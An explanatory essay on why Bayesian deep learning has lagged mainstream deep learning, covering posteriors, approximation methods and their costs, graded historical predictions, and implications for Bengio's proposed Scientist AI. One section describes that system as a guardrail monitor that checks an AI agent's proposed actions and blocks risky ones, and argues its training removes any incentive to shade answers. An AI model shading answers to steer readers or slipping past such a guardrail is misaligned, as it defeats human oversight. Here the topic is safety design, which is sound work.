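# Why Bayesian deep learning has lagged mainstream deep learning, and what that implies for Scientist AI timelines

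## What is Bayesian deep learning, and what is a Scientist AI?

Bayesian deep learning combines neural networks with Bayesian statistics. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the data. The Bayesian version gives each plausible setting a probability and predicts by averaging over them. The aim is a network that gives less confident answers where it has little or no data. The idea goes back at least to work by David MacKay and Radford Neal in the 1990s, but it has remained marginal in large-scale AI. *Position* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024), a manifesto for the field by 25 of its researchers, called mainstream adoption "sluggish" and named scalability as the main impediment.

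A Scientist AI is a much newer idea. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and a dozen co-authors proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as an alternative to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals. A Scientist AI would only explain the world and estimate how probable statements about it are. Those estimates are supposed to be Bayesian, which links the proposal to Bayesian deep learning.

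### From Bayes' rule to a prediction

Write $w$ for a setting of the network's weights and $D$ for the training data. Each setting of the weights makes the network compute a different function, so each counts as a hypothesis about how inputs relate to outputs. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after one has seen the data:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The term $p(w)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before any data came in. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ measures how well the hypothesis accounts for the data. Their product, divided by a constant $p(D)$ that makes all the probabilities add up to one, is the posterior. To forecast an output $y$ for a new input $x$, a Bayesian collects the forecast of every hypothesis and weights each by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

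$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Ordinary training skips the integral. It looks for the single setting $\hat{w}$ with the highest score,

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w \,\bigl[\log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w)\bigr],$$

and then uses $p(y \mid x, \hat{w})$ as the forecast. This $\hat{w}$ is a point estimate. A prior does appear in the formula, and a very common trick of ordinary training, a penalty on large weights, amounts to a Gaussian prior. It is tempting to conclude that everyone is a Bayesian already. Wilson (2019), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, rejects that reading: what makes a method Bayesian, on his account, is the averaging, and a method that optimizes its way to one hypothesis has bet everything on it, prior or no prior. One can also see ordinary training as a very poor approximation to the Bayesian answer, one that replaces the whole posterior with an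 infinitely thin spike at $\hat{w}$.

An invented example shows how the bet can go wrong. A network must learn to judge whether mushrooms are poisonous from twenty examples, of which ten are large, red and poisonous and ten are small, brown and harmless. Two hypotheses fit these examples. One is that red mushrooms are poisonous, and the other is that large ones are. Suppose each rule allows for 2% exceptions, and so assigns a probability of 0.98 to every label in the data. The likelihood is then 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 0.67, for both rules. If the two rules had equal priors, each has a posterior of one half.

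Now a small red mushroom turns up.

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Forecast that the small red mushroom is poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| Colour decides | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Size decides | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Average over both | – | 0.50 |

Ordinary training produces one of the rules in the first two rows. Both fit the data equally well, so the training objective doesn't favor either, and an accident such as the random starting weights can determine which one the model learns. The user sees either 98% or 2% and can't tell from that number that the opposite answer had equal support. The Bayesian average is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.50, which is the right probability to report to someone about to eat the mushroom.

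If the data had included a handful of small red mushrooms, one rule would have lost nearly all its probability, and the average and the point estimate would have agreed. Averaging helps only when the posterior is spread out, and how often that is true of real networks is an empirical question. Wilson argues that it is usually true of deep networks, because they have so many weights that the data cannot determine their values. He points to experiments that found long valleys in the space of weights, along which the fit to the training data hardly changes but the predictions on new data differ meaningfully.

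The averaging also assumes that one of the hypotheses is correct and that we just don't know which. Suppose a mushroom is poisonous only if it is both red and large. Neither rule captures that. As examples accumulate, the posterior concentrates on whichever rule errs less often, and the forecasts grow more confident without becoming right. Wilson concedes that a Bayesian average can get worse with more data in such a case. He replies that modern networks are flexible enough to contain a good hypothesis, which is plausible for networks but less obviously so for other sets of hypotheses.

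### Epistemic uncertainty and calibration

The 50% forecast for the small red mushroom comes from ignorance about which rule holds. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more data would reduce it, and here one more observation would remove most of it. If the mushroom is poisonous, the probability of the colour rule rises from 0.5 to 0.98, and the forecast for the next small red mushroom rises to 96%.

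In a second wood, half of the small red mushrooms really are poisonous and no visible sign tells them apart. The correct forecast is again 50%, but seeing more examples like these won't change it. Statisticians call this second kind aleatoric uncertainty, and the usual example is noise in a measuring instrument. The forecast is the same in both woods, but the hypotheses disagree in the first (0.98 against 0.02) and all agree on one half in the second. A point estimate uses only one hypothesis, so it can't show whether hypotheses disagree.

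Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty call for different responses. When the uncertainty is epistemic, it makes sense to collect more examples or hand the case to a human expert, and Papamarkou and colleagues list both among the main uses of Bayesian deep learning. Collecting more examples of the same kind is a waste of money if the uncertainty is aleatoric.

Calibration is a different property and is simpler to measure. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ordinary neural networks tend to be poorly calibrated. An image classifier, for example, ends in a step called the softmax, which turns its raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers look like probabilities, but the highest is typically larger than the rate at which the network is right. Wilson cites 2017 measurements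 of this by Guo and colleagues, and attributes much of the problem to neglected epistemic uncertainty, because training treats the weights as known even though the data leave them uncertain.

Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, go further and credit the Bayesian approach with estimates that are well founded and well calibrated. The claim that they are well founded is safer than the claim that they are well calibrated. A posterior is only as good as its prior and hypotheses, as the red-and-large mushroom shows, and every practical method only approximates the posterior. Good calibration also doesn't prove that a forecaster knows much. If half the mushrooms in a wood are poisonous, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone.

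### How to approximate a posterior

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real network, because it runs over every setting of millions or even billions of weights. Researchers have tried several ways to approximate it.

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution from a simple family, often Gaussians, using ordinary optimization to find the closest one. Because the posterior can't be computed directly, the optimizer instead maximizes the evidence lower bound, which requires only the prior and the likelihood and is highest for that same distribution.

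The Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian on the trained weights of an ordinary network. The Gaussian is wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where the loss curves steeply. It describes only the region around those weights, so it leaves out other, equally good solutions elsewhere.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through the space of possible weights. The rules of the walk ensure that, in the long run, it spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. It therefore converges on the true posterior, but in a large network this can take too long to be practical.

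A deep ensemble is the simplest of these methods. It averages the predictions of several copies of the same network, each trained from a different random start. Wilson argues that this average approximates the posterior predictive distribution rather well, because separate runs tend to find different explanations of the data. Many researchers had first regarded deep ensembles as a rival to Bayesian methods.

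All of these methods start from scratch on each new dataset. Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance, and is named after the accounting practice of spreading a large initial expense over years of use. It suits problems that are easy in one direction and hard in the other, which Bengio and colleagues illustrate with wet grass. It is easy to estimate the probability that the grass is wet if it has rained, but hard to estimate the probability of rain given wet grass, because one has to weigh up snow, sleet, a neighbour's sprinkler and every other possible cause. A computer can simulate the easy direction as often as one likes. In each round it draws a cause from the prior, draws the effects of that cause, and trains a neural network to assign a probability to the cause given the effects. The answers that minimize the network's loss over many rounds are the posterior probabilities.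 After training, the network can return an approximate posterior for a new case in a single pass. In the mushroom example, a programmer would invent a million woods, each with its own rule about what is poisonous, and train one network to predict whether the twenty-first mushroom from any wood is poisonous, given the first twenty. The network may do badly on a problem unlike any it was trained on.

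### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI relies on amortized inference, and the current version has two parts, a Predictor and an Explainer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Predictor as a neural network that takes a statement in ordinary language, along with some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. The Explainer proposes hypotheses that bear on the question, as a proof sketch bears on whether a conjecture holds. The Predictor also rates these hypotheses, and the system can average over them to improve on its first answer. Human writing enters the training data mostly as a record that somebody made a claim, so the system has to work out for itself whether the claim is true. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), by Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, describes this as the difference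 between "someone claimed X is true" and "X is true". Training rewards the Predictor only for how well it accounts for a fixed body of data, never for the effects of its answers on the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that a system trained this way has no incentive to shade an answer to steer the reader.

Much of the safety argument depends on the Bayesian part. One use that Bengio and colleagues foresee is a guardrail, a component that checks the actions an AI agent proposes and blocks those with too high a probability of harm. Suppose the limit is 5%, and two theories explain all the available evidence equally well. The proposed action has a 98% probability of harm under the first theory and 2% under the second. As in the mushroom example, a predictor that uses only the second theory estimates the risk at 2%, so the guardrail allows the action. A predictor that averages the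 two theories estimates it at 50%, so the guardrail blocks the action. The 2025 proposal gives essentially this argument for using a posterior, without the numbers.

The two approaches assign probabilities to different things, though. In Bayesian deep learning, a hypothesis is a setting of the network's weights, a list of numbers that no one can interpret. In the Scientist AI, a hypothesis is a theory about the world, written out in statements. Its prior probability shrinks exponentially with the length of its description, so if two theories fit the data equally well, the shorter one is considered more probable. According to the 2025 proposal, most earlier work tried to represent a distribution over neural networks, whereas the Scientist AI would use one neural network to generate a distribution over explanations. The paper also acknowledges that researchers had so far tried such methods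 only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for a network far smaller than the leading models to write out. No one had yet shown whether the methods would scale further.

Timing matters because Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so a Scientist AI that arrives years after powerful agents would come too late to guard the first of them. Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, an article on the launch of LawZero in June 2025, already described OpenAI and Google as investing heavily in agents. The 2025 proposal allows for this risk with a two-stage plan. In the short term, the researchers would fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail with weaker assurances. Later, they would build the full version by training a new network from scratch on the Bayesian objective.

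The slow progress of Bayesian deep learning is one reason to expect slow progress on the Scientist AI. Both need to average over more hypotheses than anyone can enumerate, both offer better uncertainty estimates in return, and Bayesian deep learning has had about thirty years to deliver them at scale. But the Scientist AI estimates a posterior over something other than network weights, and uses a different method, so it may avoid the problem if the weights were the cause. The outlook may also differ between the two stages of the plan, since a fine-tuned guardrail inherits the abilities of a model that someone else has already trained.

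## What was predicted for Bayesian machine learning, and what happened?

People have predicted a large role for Bayesian machine learning since at least the early 1990s, but they meant different technologies. Some meant Bayesian neural networks, which have a posterior distribution over their weights. Others meant graphical models, which are diagrams of named variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with probabilities attached to the links. Still others meant probabilistic programming, in which a statistician writes a model as a short program and software does the inference. All three use Bayes' rule, but the success of one is only weak evidence about the others.

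We judge each prediction by its own wording. We count it as met if what it described happened, partly met if that happened on a smaller scale or for only some of the tasks it named, and unmet if other methods took over the role it predicted for Bayesian ones.

### Bayesian neural networks in the 1990s

MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, offered error bars on a network's weights and outputs, and an objective way to compare one model with another. The comparison uses the term $p(D)$ from Bayes' rule, known as the evidence:

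$$p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

A model's evidence is the probability it gave to the data in advance, averaged over its prior. Suppose a rigid model could have produced ten datasets and a flexible model a thousand, with each model's datasets equally probable. If both could have produced the observed dataset, the evidence is 1/10 for the rigid model and 1/1,000 for the flexible one. The evidence favors the simpler model by a hundred to one, without any added penalty for complexity. MacKay reported that networks with higher evidence tended to do better on new data, as long as the model suited the problem.

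MacKay used the Laplace approximation, while Neal's (1994) doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, used Markov chain Monte Carlo. Neal's version follows the slope of the posterior, so it can take long steps through the space of weights where a plain random walk would wander back and forth. It gave good results on small datasets and let him use large networks without shrinking them to suit the amount of data, but he warned that the computation was "very demanding".

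Another of Neal's results helped a competing method, the Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions that statisticians can update with matrix operations. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of contributions from its hidden units. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors, then by the central limit theorem the sum approaches a Gaussian distribution as the number of units grows, and the prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process. Almost three decades later, Neal (2022) said in a talk, *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, that with this prior one doesn't need the network at all.

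In the same talk, he still vouched for his method on problems of "moderate scale". His largest example was a network with 239,370 weights that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The sampler took 11 days on one graphics card to go through the 45,000 training images 100,000 times. A model with a billion weights would be about 4,000 times as large. Neal's original claim about small datasets has therefore held up, though MacKay's word "practical" has held up less well. Researchers still use the Laplace approximation, but as late as 2020 some of them remarked that nobody had publicized an industrial deployment of a Bayesian neural network.

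### Graphical models at Microsoft and Stanford

*Improbable Inspiration* (Helm, 1996), a Los Angeles Times story, reports that Steve Ballmer of Microsoft doubted the company's plan to invest heavily in an online guide to local entertainment. Bill Gates told him that Microsoft's competitive advantage was its expertise in Bayesian networks, which are graphical models that map causes and effects. Asked when computers would understand speech, Gates again brought up Bayesian systems.

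Microsoft hired three pioneers of the field in 1993, and by 1996 it was using their networks to diagnose printer faults over the web and to guess what help Office users needed. With a Bayesian system, Ricoh's copier help desk answered twice as many questions in almost half the time. Microsoft also credits the work of David Heckerman, one of the three, with helping people filter junk mail. These systems were feasible partly because experts could supply much of the structure, and because they had far fewer variables than a neural network has weights.

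Still, it is hard to name a market that Microsoft won because of Bayesian networks. Speech recognizers in 1996 already used hidden Markov models, a simple kind of graphical model, but the later jump in accuracy came from deep learning.

Technology Review's *10 Emerging Technologies That Will Change Your World* (2004) included Bayesian machine learning, represented by Daphne Koller of Stanford University. Her program searched data on thousands of genes for cases where the activity of some genes could explain changes in others. It found interactions biologists already knew, as well as the functions of several regulators that had puzzled them. The magazine expected such methods to advance translation, microchip manufacturing and drug discovery. Intel's research director, David Tennenhouse, expected them to affect "everything we do with computers".

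The editors' only deadline was "next year or next decade", which makes their prediction hard to prove wrong. On the same list, Yuqing Gao of IBM made a prediction that can be checked, which was that in ten years everyone might have translation software on a phone.

Translation and drug discovery, two of the fields the magazine named, had different outcomes. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024), credits large-scale deep learning with practically all the recent advances in several fields, among them language processing, which includes translation. But the thesis also says that probabilistic methods still lead where uncertainty has to guide a search, such as in automated chemical design, which is close to what the magazine hoped for in drug discovery.

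### Big data and deep learning

By the 2010s, neural networks were popular again and growing fast. In *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2014) thought this would make Bayesian methods "increasingly relevant" because they would protect against overfitting, which happens when a model memorizes chance patterns in its training data and then does badly on new cases. They argued that the useful information in a dataset grows more slowly than the dataset itself, while models were already reaching billions of weights, so the models would have plenty of spare capacity to memorize chance patterns.

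The argument was reasonable, but large networks mostly worked without a posterior. Neal writes that practitioners instead collected much more data, stopped training early, and used tricks such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. He asks why this works. Papamarkou and colleagues even attribute part of deep learning's success to the surplus of weights. Dropout and the penalty on large weights both have Bayesian interpretations, so a Bayesian can claim some credit, but that is a much smaller claim than the one made in 2014.

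Wang and Yeung (2016), in *Towards Bayesian Deep Learning*, used "Bayesian deep learning" to mean a deep network joined to a graphical model. In their medical diagnosis example, the network would process the scan and the graphical model would infer the cause of the symptoms. They considered such inference beyond conventional deep learning. Large language models now do a great deal of inference and planning without a graphical model.

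Wang and Yeung noted that early methods for Bayesian neural networks in the usual sense had failed to catch on because they did not scale, but thought recent advances had brought practical adoption closer. The 2024 position paper still described adoption as sluggish in both research and applications.

| Year | Prediction | Technology | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | MacKay: a Bayesian framework is practical for neural networks | Bayesian neural networks | Partly met |
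| 1994 | Neal: sampling works well on small datasets | Bayesian neural networks | Met |
| 1996 | Gates, in Helm: Bayesian networks are Microsoft's competitive advantage | Graphical models | Partly met |
| 1996 | Gates, in Helm: Bayesian systems are critical to understanding speech | Graphical models | Unmet |
| 2004 | Technology Review: Bayesian learning will advance translation, chipmaking and drug discovery | Mostly graphical models | Partly met |
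| 2014 | Zhu and colleagues: larger models make Bayesian methods more relevant | Bayesian methods in general | Unmet |
| 2016 | Wang and Yeung: higher-level reasoning calls for graphical models joined to deep networks | Graphical models with neural networks | Unmet |
| 2016 | Wang and Yeung: recent advances bring practical adoption closer | Bayesian neural networks | Unmet |

Only the narrowest prediction was fully met, and it was closer to an experimental result than to a forecast. Several of the other grades are debatable, especially where the predictions were vaguely worded, but only a very generous grader would count the broad predictions as successes.

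### Successes outside large neural networks

The table leaves out several Bayesian methods that became standard tools. Gaussian processes are the clearest example. Papamarkou and colleagues write that they remain the preferred Bayesian approach for computationally demanding work such as scientific discovery. Bayesian optimization, which searches for the best design when each trial takes a lot of time or money, also usually uses them. After each trial, the method updates its distribution over functions, then picks a design to try next that looks promising or is still very uncertain.

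The best-known success in probabilistic programming is Stan, free software that statisticians in many sciences use to fit models by Markov chain Monte Carlo. One success in deep learning is the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. Some well-known image generators use it as a component.

None of these needs a posterior over the weights of a large network. A Gaussian process has no network weights, and Stan's users typically fit models with far fewer unknowns than a large network has. A variational autoencoder does contain a large network, but its weights are a point estimate. It uses amortized inference to approximate the posterior over a short hidden code for each image. Bayesian methods have therefore done well in machine learning, including deep learning, even though attempts to put a posterior on a large network's weights have not.

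### The field's own verdict in 2024

Papamarkou and colleagues reject the idea that adoption has been slow because nobody needs uncertainty estimates any more. In January 2024 they asked two popular chatbots a question about sulfuric acid, written in a text notation that chemists use and anyone can look up on Wikipedia. The chatbots gave wrong answers with great confidence.

The first problem they identify is approximating the posterior. The Laplace approximation and the usual variational methods cover only one solution. Both can also give different results when the same network is written in different parameters, which shouldn't happen with a real probability distribution. Sampling methods explore more widely but converge more slowly than ordinary training. Deep ensembles are hard to beat, and it was still an open question whether any scalable Bayesian method could do so. For a large language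 model, even an ensemble may need too much compute.

Priors are also hard to choose. Nobody knows what a given weight does, so nobody can say what value to expect for it. The prior over functions is what matters for predictions, but attempts to specify it directly run into mathematical difficulties or need computationally demanding approximations. Scale is another problem, because good approximate methods could handle only millions of weights in 2024, when leading models had billions. Few researchers had tried Bayesian methods on language models.

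The explanation so far has mostly been computing demands. Yet the same paper calls it a misconception that Bayesian neural networks are inherently slow or wasteful of memory. One method builds its posterior from the path that ordinary training already takes, with almost no extra computation, and another needs up to four times fewer parameters than an ordinary network. If such methods were available, computing demands can't be the only reason so few people used them. The paper hints that limited usefulness was another. It accepts that unless uncertainty estimates take no more computation than a point estimate, it may be wiser to spend the computing power on a more accurate model. It also calls for "more meaningful applications" to show that the principles work beyond a proof of concept. Faster algorithms would only partly address that concern about usefulness.

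The research agenda calls for samplers that can jump between distant solutions, perhaps with the help of a generative network that learns to turn simple random noise into posterior samples. Other samplers would explore only a small part of the space of weights. Hybrid methods would be Bayesian about one part of the network, such as its last layer, and use point estimates elsewhere. Deep kernel processes would drop the weights and put probabilities on measures of similarity between inputs. The agenda also calls for dedicated hardware, software as easy to use as ordinary deep learning tools, and ways to compress Bayesian networks. It recommends testing on tasks where a system has to choose its next experiment, because standard image benchmarks reward accuracy alone and usually favor non-Bayesian methods.

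A short paragraph near the end of the paper describes a "Bayesian meta-model", which would be trained in advance and then adapted to many tasks, as language models are. This would extend amortized inference, and it is the item in the paper closest to a Scientist AI. The paragraph presents the idea as a question, whereas samplers for network weights have their own section.

They conclude that there is a "clear path forward" and that Bayesian deep learning will become a crucial part of more mature AI, but they give no date. All 25 have a professional stake in the field, so their admission that adoption has been slow is more persuasive than their confidence in a revival.

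### Objections from inside and outside the field

Antorán Cabiscol works on the same problem but disagrees about what to attempt, and regards rebuilding deep learning from the ground up on Bayesian lines as "a lost cause". In the thesis, Antorán Cabiscol argues that a modern network has too many hypotheses to score against the data, and that with a large dataset each score takes a lot of computation and only a small region of weights fits well.

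The alternative is to let others train the network and add uncertainty estimates afterwards. The thesis does this for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights, trained on 1.2 million pictures. To the author's knowledge, this was the first Bayesian inference at that scale that didn't assume some of the weights were independent of each other. The method is still a local approximation, because it treats the network as approximately linear around its trained weights. Papamarkou and colleagues support the kind of work in the thesis, but their agenda also includes more of the ambitious projects that its author would give up.

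People outside the field have tended to object that Bayesian methods are slow. Zhu and colleagues reported complaints from practitioners that the methods were often too slow even for small problems. Bayesian methods also have a rival in conformal prediction, which needs no posterior. It takes an existing model, measures the model's errors on cases held back from training, and widens its predictions until they contain the truth as often as the user wants. Papamarkou and colleagues grant that the results are well calibrated, but object that the guarantee depends on the cases being exchangeable (roughly, that their order doesn't matter), which is often false of data that change over time. Conformal prediction is probably the easier choice for users whose data meet that condition and who only want reliable error bars.

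### Were the predictions wrong or only early?

The predictions for speech and translation were wrong about the method. Computers did learn to do both, as Gates and Technology Review expected, but through deep learning rather than graphical models. Allowing more time would not have made the predictions about graphical models correct.

Bad timing is a more plausible excuse for Bayesian neural networks. Confidently wrong chatbots show that there is still demand for uncertainty estimates, and the methods have scaled from Neal's 239,370 weights to the 25 million in ResNet-50. By 2026 some researchers claimed that sampling had become computationally practical. But people have named computation as the obstacle for thirty years: Neal in 1994, Zhu and colleagues in 2014, Wang and Yeung in 2016, and the position paper in 2024. Computers improved greatly over that time, but the networks grew too.

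Suppose a posterior takes ten times as much compute as a point estimate. A computer ten times as fast could compute the posterior for last year's network in the time the point estimate used to take. It could also train a much larger network with a point estimate, and developers have generally preferred the larger network. On this view, faster hardware alone won't lead developers to adopt posteriors. Either posteriors have to take less compute relative to point estimates, or people have to value the uncertainty estimates more than they have so far.

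People also remember Bayesian methods selectively, and sometimes unfairly. Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip, is probably the most famous Bayesian product ever sold, and people remember it as a nuisance. According to *In praise of Bayes*, an article in The Economist, the Bayesian part inferred what users were trying to do once they had asked for help, while a non-Bayesian method determined when the paper clip popped up uninvited. Bayesian junk-mail filters worked without drawing attention, and few users had any reason to know that Bayes' rule was involved.

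A long run of disappointment doesn't prove that a technology has no future. In 1996 Helm presented Bayesian networks as the remedy for the limits of neural networks, which could not "predict the unforeseen" and needed more data than anyone could collect for some tasks. Someone assessing neural networks then would have rated them poorly, and would have been badly wrong within twenty years. Neural networks recovered when data and computing power became plentiful, because ordinary training keeps working as networks grow. Bayesian neural networks have benefited less from growth, because each increase in size also makes the posterior harder to compute.

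## Why is a posterior over network weights so expensive?

A posterior over weights has to describe how each weight can vary and how it varies with every other weight. The number of pairs grows with the square of the network's size. A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and it runs once for each word or part of a word it produces. Every method of approximating the posterior adds to the storage, the training or the computation for each answer, and the methods that add little do so by ignoring part of the posterior.

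### Gaussian approximations

A Gaussian over the weights needs a mean for each weight and a covariance matrix, which records the variance of each weight and its relation to every other weight. For the 7-billion-weight model, the matrix has

$$(7 \times 10^9)^2 = 4.9 \times 10^{19}$$

entries, or about 98 billion gigabytes. The matrix is symmetric, so half of it would do, but that hardly helps. Computing with it is just as hopeless. Inverting a matrix takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of its width, here about $3.4 \times 10^{29}$. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ operations per second would need roughly 11,000 years. Antorán Cabiscol notes that one can instead make the cost cubic in the number of training examples times the number of outputs. For the ResNet-50 in the thesis that product is 1.2 billion, which is even larger than its 25 million weights.

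The Laplace approximation gets its covariance by inverting the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the weights of an ordinary trained network. Hauberg (2026), in *Bayesian deep learning*, a lecture for doctoral students, points out that the loss of a real network can curve downward in some directions, which would produce an impossible negative variance. The usual remedy is to modify the Hessian so that it has no downward curvature.

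Since nobody can store the full matrix for a large network, researchers keep only part of it:

- A diagonal Gaussian keeps one variance per weight and treats the weights as independent. The 7-billion-weight model then needs 14 billion stored numbers, twice as many as before.
- A Kronecker-factored Gaussian, which Arbel and colleagues describe, ignores correlations between layers and approximates those within a layer by combining two small matrices. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Its full covariance would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, but the two small matrices have only 33.6 million between them.
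- A last-layer Gaussian treats every other layer as known. Even so, a last layer with 4,096 inputs and a vocabulary of 32,000 has 131 million weights, so it too needs a simplified covariance.

These versions need little extra computation. Papamarkou and colleagues say a Laplace approximation adds a few passes through the training data, and *Laplace Redux* (2021) found it competitive with variational methods and ensembles. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that even the last-layer version can reduce overconfidence. But Hauberg writes that Laplace approximations over all the weights work tolerably in small networks and badly in larger ones, that other Bayesian approximations follow the same pattern, and that last-layer results are "hit-or-miss".

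Variational inference learns the means and variances during training, by choosing the distribution $q$ with the highest evidence lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the data, averaged over draws from $q$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes $q$ for differing from the prior. The most common version, mean-field, uses a diagonal Gaussian, so the optimizer adjusts two numbers for every weight.

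A related method, SWAG, saves copies of the weights near the end of ordinary training and fits a Gaussian to them. According to *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), this adds very little training time but uses a lot of memory. Twenty copies of the 7-billion-weight model would hold 140 billion numbers.

All these methods also increase the compute needed for each answer. Averaging over a Gaussian posterior typically means drawing several settings of the weights and running the network with each, so ten draws require ten forward passes for every answer. The last-layer version largely avoids this because the rest of the network needs to run only once.

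### Ensembles and samplers

A deep ensemble needs no covariance matrix, but ten members with 7 billion weights each require ten training runs, storage for 70 billion weights and ten forward passes per answer. The ensemble approximates the posterior with ten point masses, one at each member's weights, and nothing guarantees that the members have found different explanations.

Markov chain Monte Carlo also stores complete copies of the network, usually many more. A thousand samples of the 7-billion-weight model would fill 14,000 gigabytes, and averaging their predictions for one input would take a thousand forward passes.

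| Method, for 7 billion weights | Numbers stored | Training | Forward passes per answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 7 billion | One run | 1 | Every other hypothesis |
| Full Gaussian | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ | One run plus about 10²⁹ operations | 10 | Solutions elsewhere |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 14 billion | Roughly one run | 10 | Solutions elsewhere and all correlations |
| Ensemble of ten | 70 billion | Ten runs | 10 | Variation around each solution |
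| Markov chain, 1,000 samples | 7 trillion | Depends on the sampler | 1,000 | Regions the chain never reaches |

The amount of computation needed for training varies enormously between samplers. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method Neal used in the 1990s, treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose low ground corresponds to high posterior probability. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and takes the end point as a candidate sample. Each step requires computing the slope, which takes a pass through the entire training set. A final accept-or-reject test corrects for the error that builds up along the path. Larger steps make the computation faster, but the test then rejects more candidates.

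Stochastic-gradient samplers estimate the slope from a small batch of examples, as ordinary training does, and usually skip the accept-or-reject test. This makes them much faster, but their samples no longer come from exactly the posterior.

### What an accurate posterior cost in 2021

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 of Google's TPU chips to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which needs a great deal of compute, on modern network designs. They wanted a reference for checking approximations that need less compute, and said they weren't proposing the method for practical use. Their main test was a 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,960 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection.

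Each sample required 70,248 steps, with one pass through the data per step, and took about an hour. The experiment used three chains, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240. In total, this was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data, while an ordinary network needed 500.

| Method | Passes through the data | Accuracy | Same top answer as the reference | Accuracy on corrupted images |
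|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 500 | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 800 | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 25,000 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Basic stochastic-gradient sampler | 10,000 per chain | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Over 60 million | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |

The 94.0% in the last row is the agreement between one chain and the other two, so it measures the reference's consistency with itself. The accurate posterior clearly beat the single network, but it beat the ensemble by only about one percentage point, with 2,400 times the computation. The ensemble also came closer to the reference than variational inference did. On photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, the accurate posterior did no better than the single network and much worse than the approximations that need less computation.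 A more accurate posterior is therefore not always more useful, even when there is enough computation to obtain it.

Language models usually see most of their training data about once. If one sample of a 7-billion-weight model also took 70,248 passes over the data, drawing it would take about as much compute as 70,000 complete training runs. Nobody knows whether a large model would need that many passes, but even a hundredth as many would make the method infeasible.

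### Symmetries, modes and priors

Much of the difficulty comes from the shape of the posterior. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of ten units has 3.6 million such orderings, and a layer of 50 has about 3 × 10⁶⁴. Under the usual priors, these orderings are all equally probable, so the posterior has a huge number of identical peaks, or modes.

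A sampler can safely miss the copies, because they all make the same forecasts. The copies are a bigger problem for a single Gaussian. Suppose one solution has unit A in the first position and unit B in the second, and its copy has them the other way round. Halfway between the two solutions, both units are the same blend of A and B, and the network may fit the data badly. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both solutions would be centered on this halfway network, so in practice Gaussian methods settle on one solution. Papamarkou and colleagues discuss constraints that would remove the duplicates, but warn that removing surplus weights could do harm, because those weights also help training.

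Other modes represent different functions, like the colour rule and the size rule for mushrooms, so missing one changes the forecast. No test can rule out a missed mode, and Izmailov and colleagues concede that most of the posterior probability could, in theory, lie in regions their sampler never found. Their evidence was still fairly encouraging. Although the three chains ended up in different parts of weight space, a single chain captured the variety of forecasts nearly as well as all three for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, by a standard convergence test. Much of the useful variety seems to lie in connected regions that one chain can explore, at least in a network of this size.

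Priors are a separate problem, because a simple prior over weights can imply implausible functions. Suppose every weight in a network with 50 units per layer has a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of one. Each unit adds up 50 random contributions, and the usual activation function sets negative values to zero, which halves the average square of those contributions. The variance therefore grows about 25-fold from layer to layer, and the standard deviation about fivefold. Over four hidden layers, the standard deviation grows by a factor of about 625. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2020) puts the standard deviation of such a network's output at roughly 1,000, for data that typically vary by about one.

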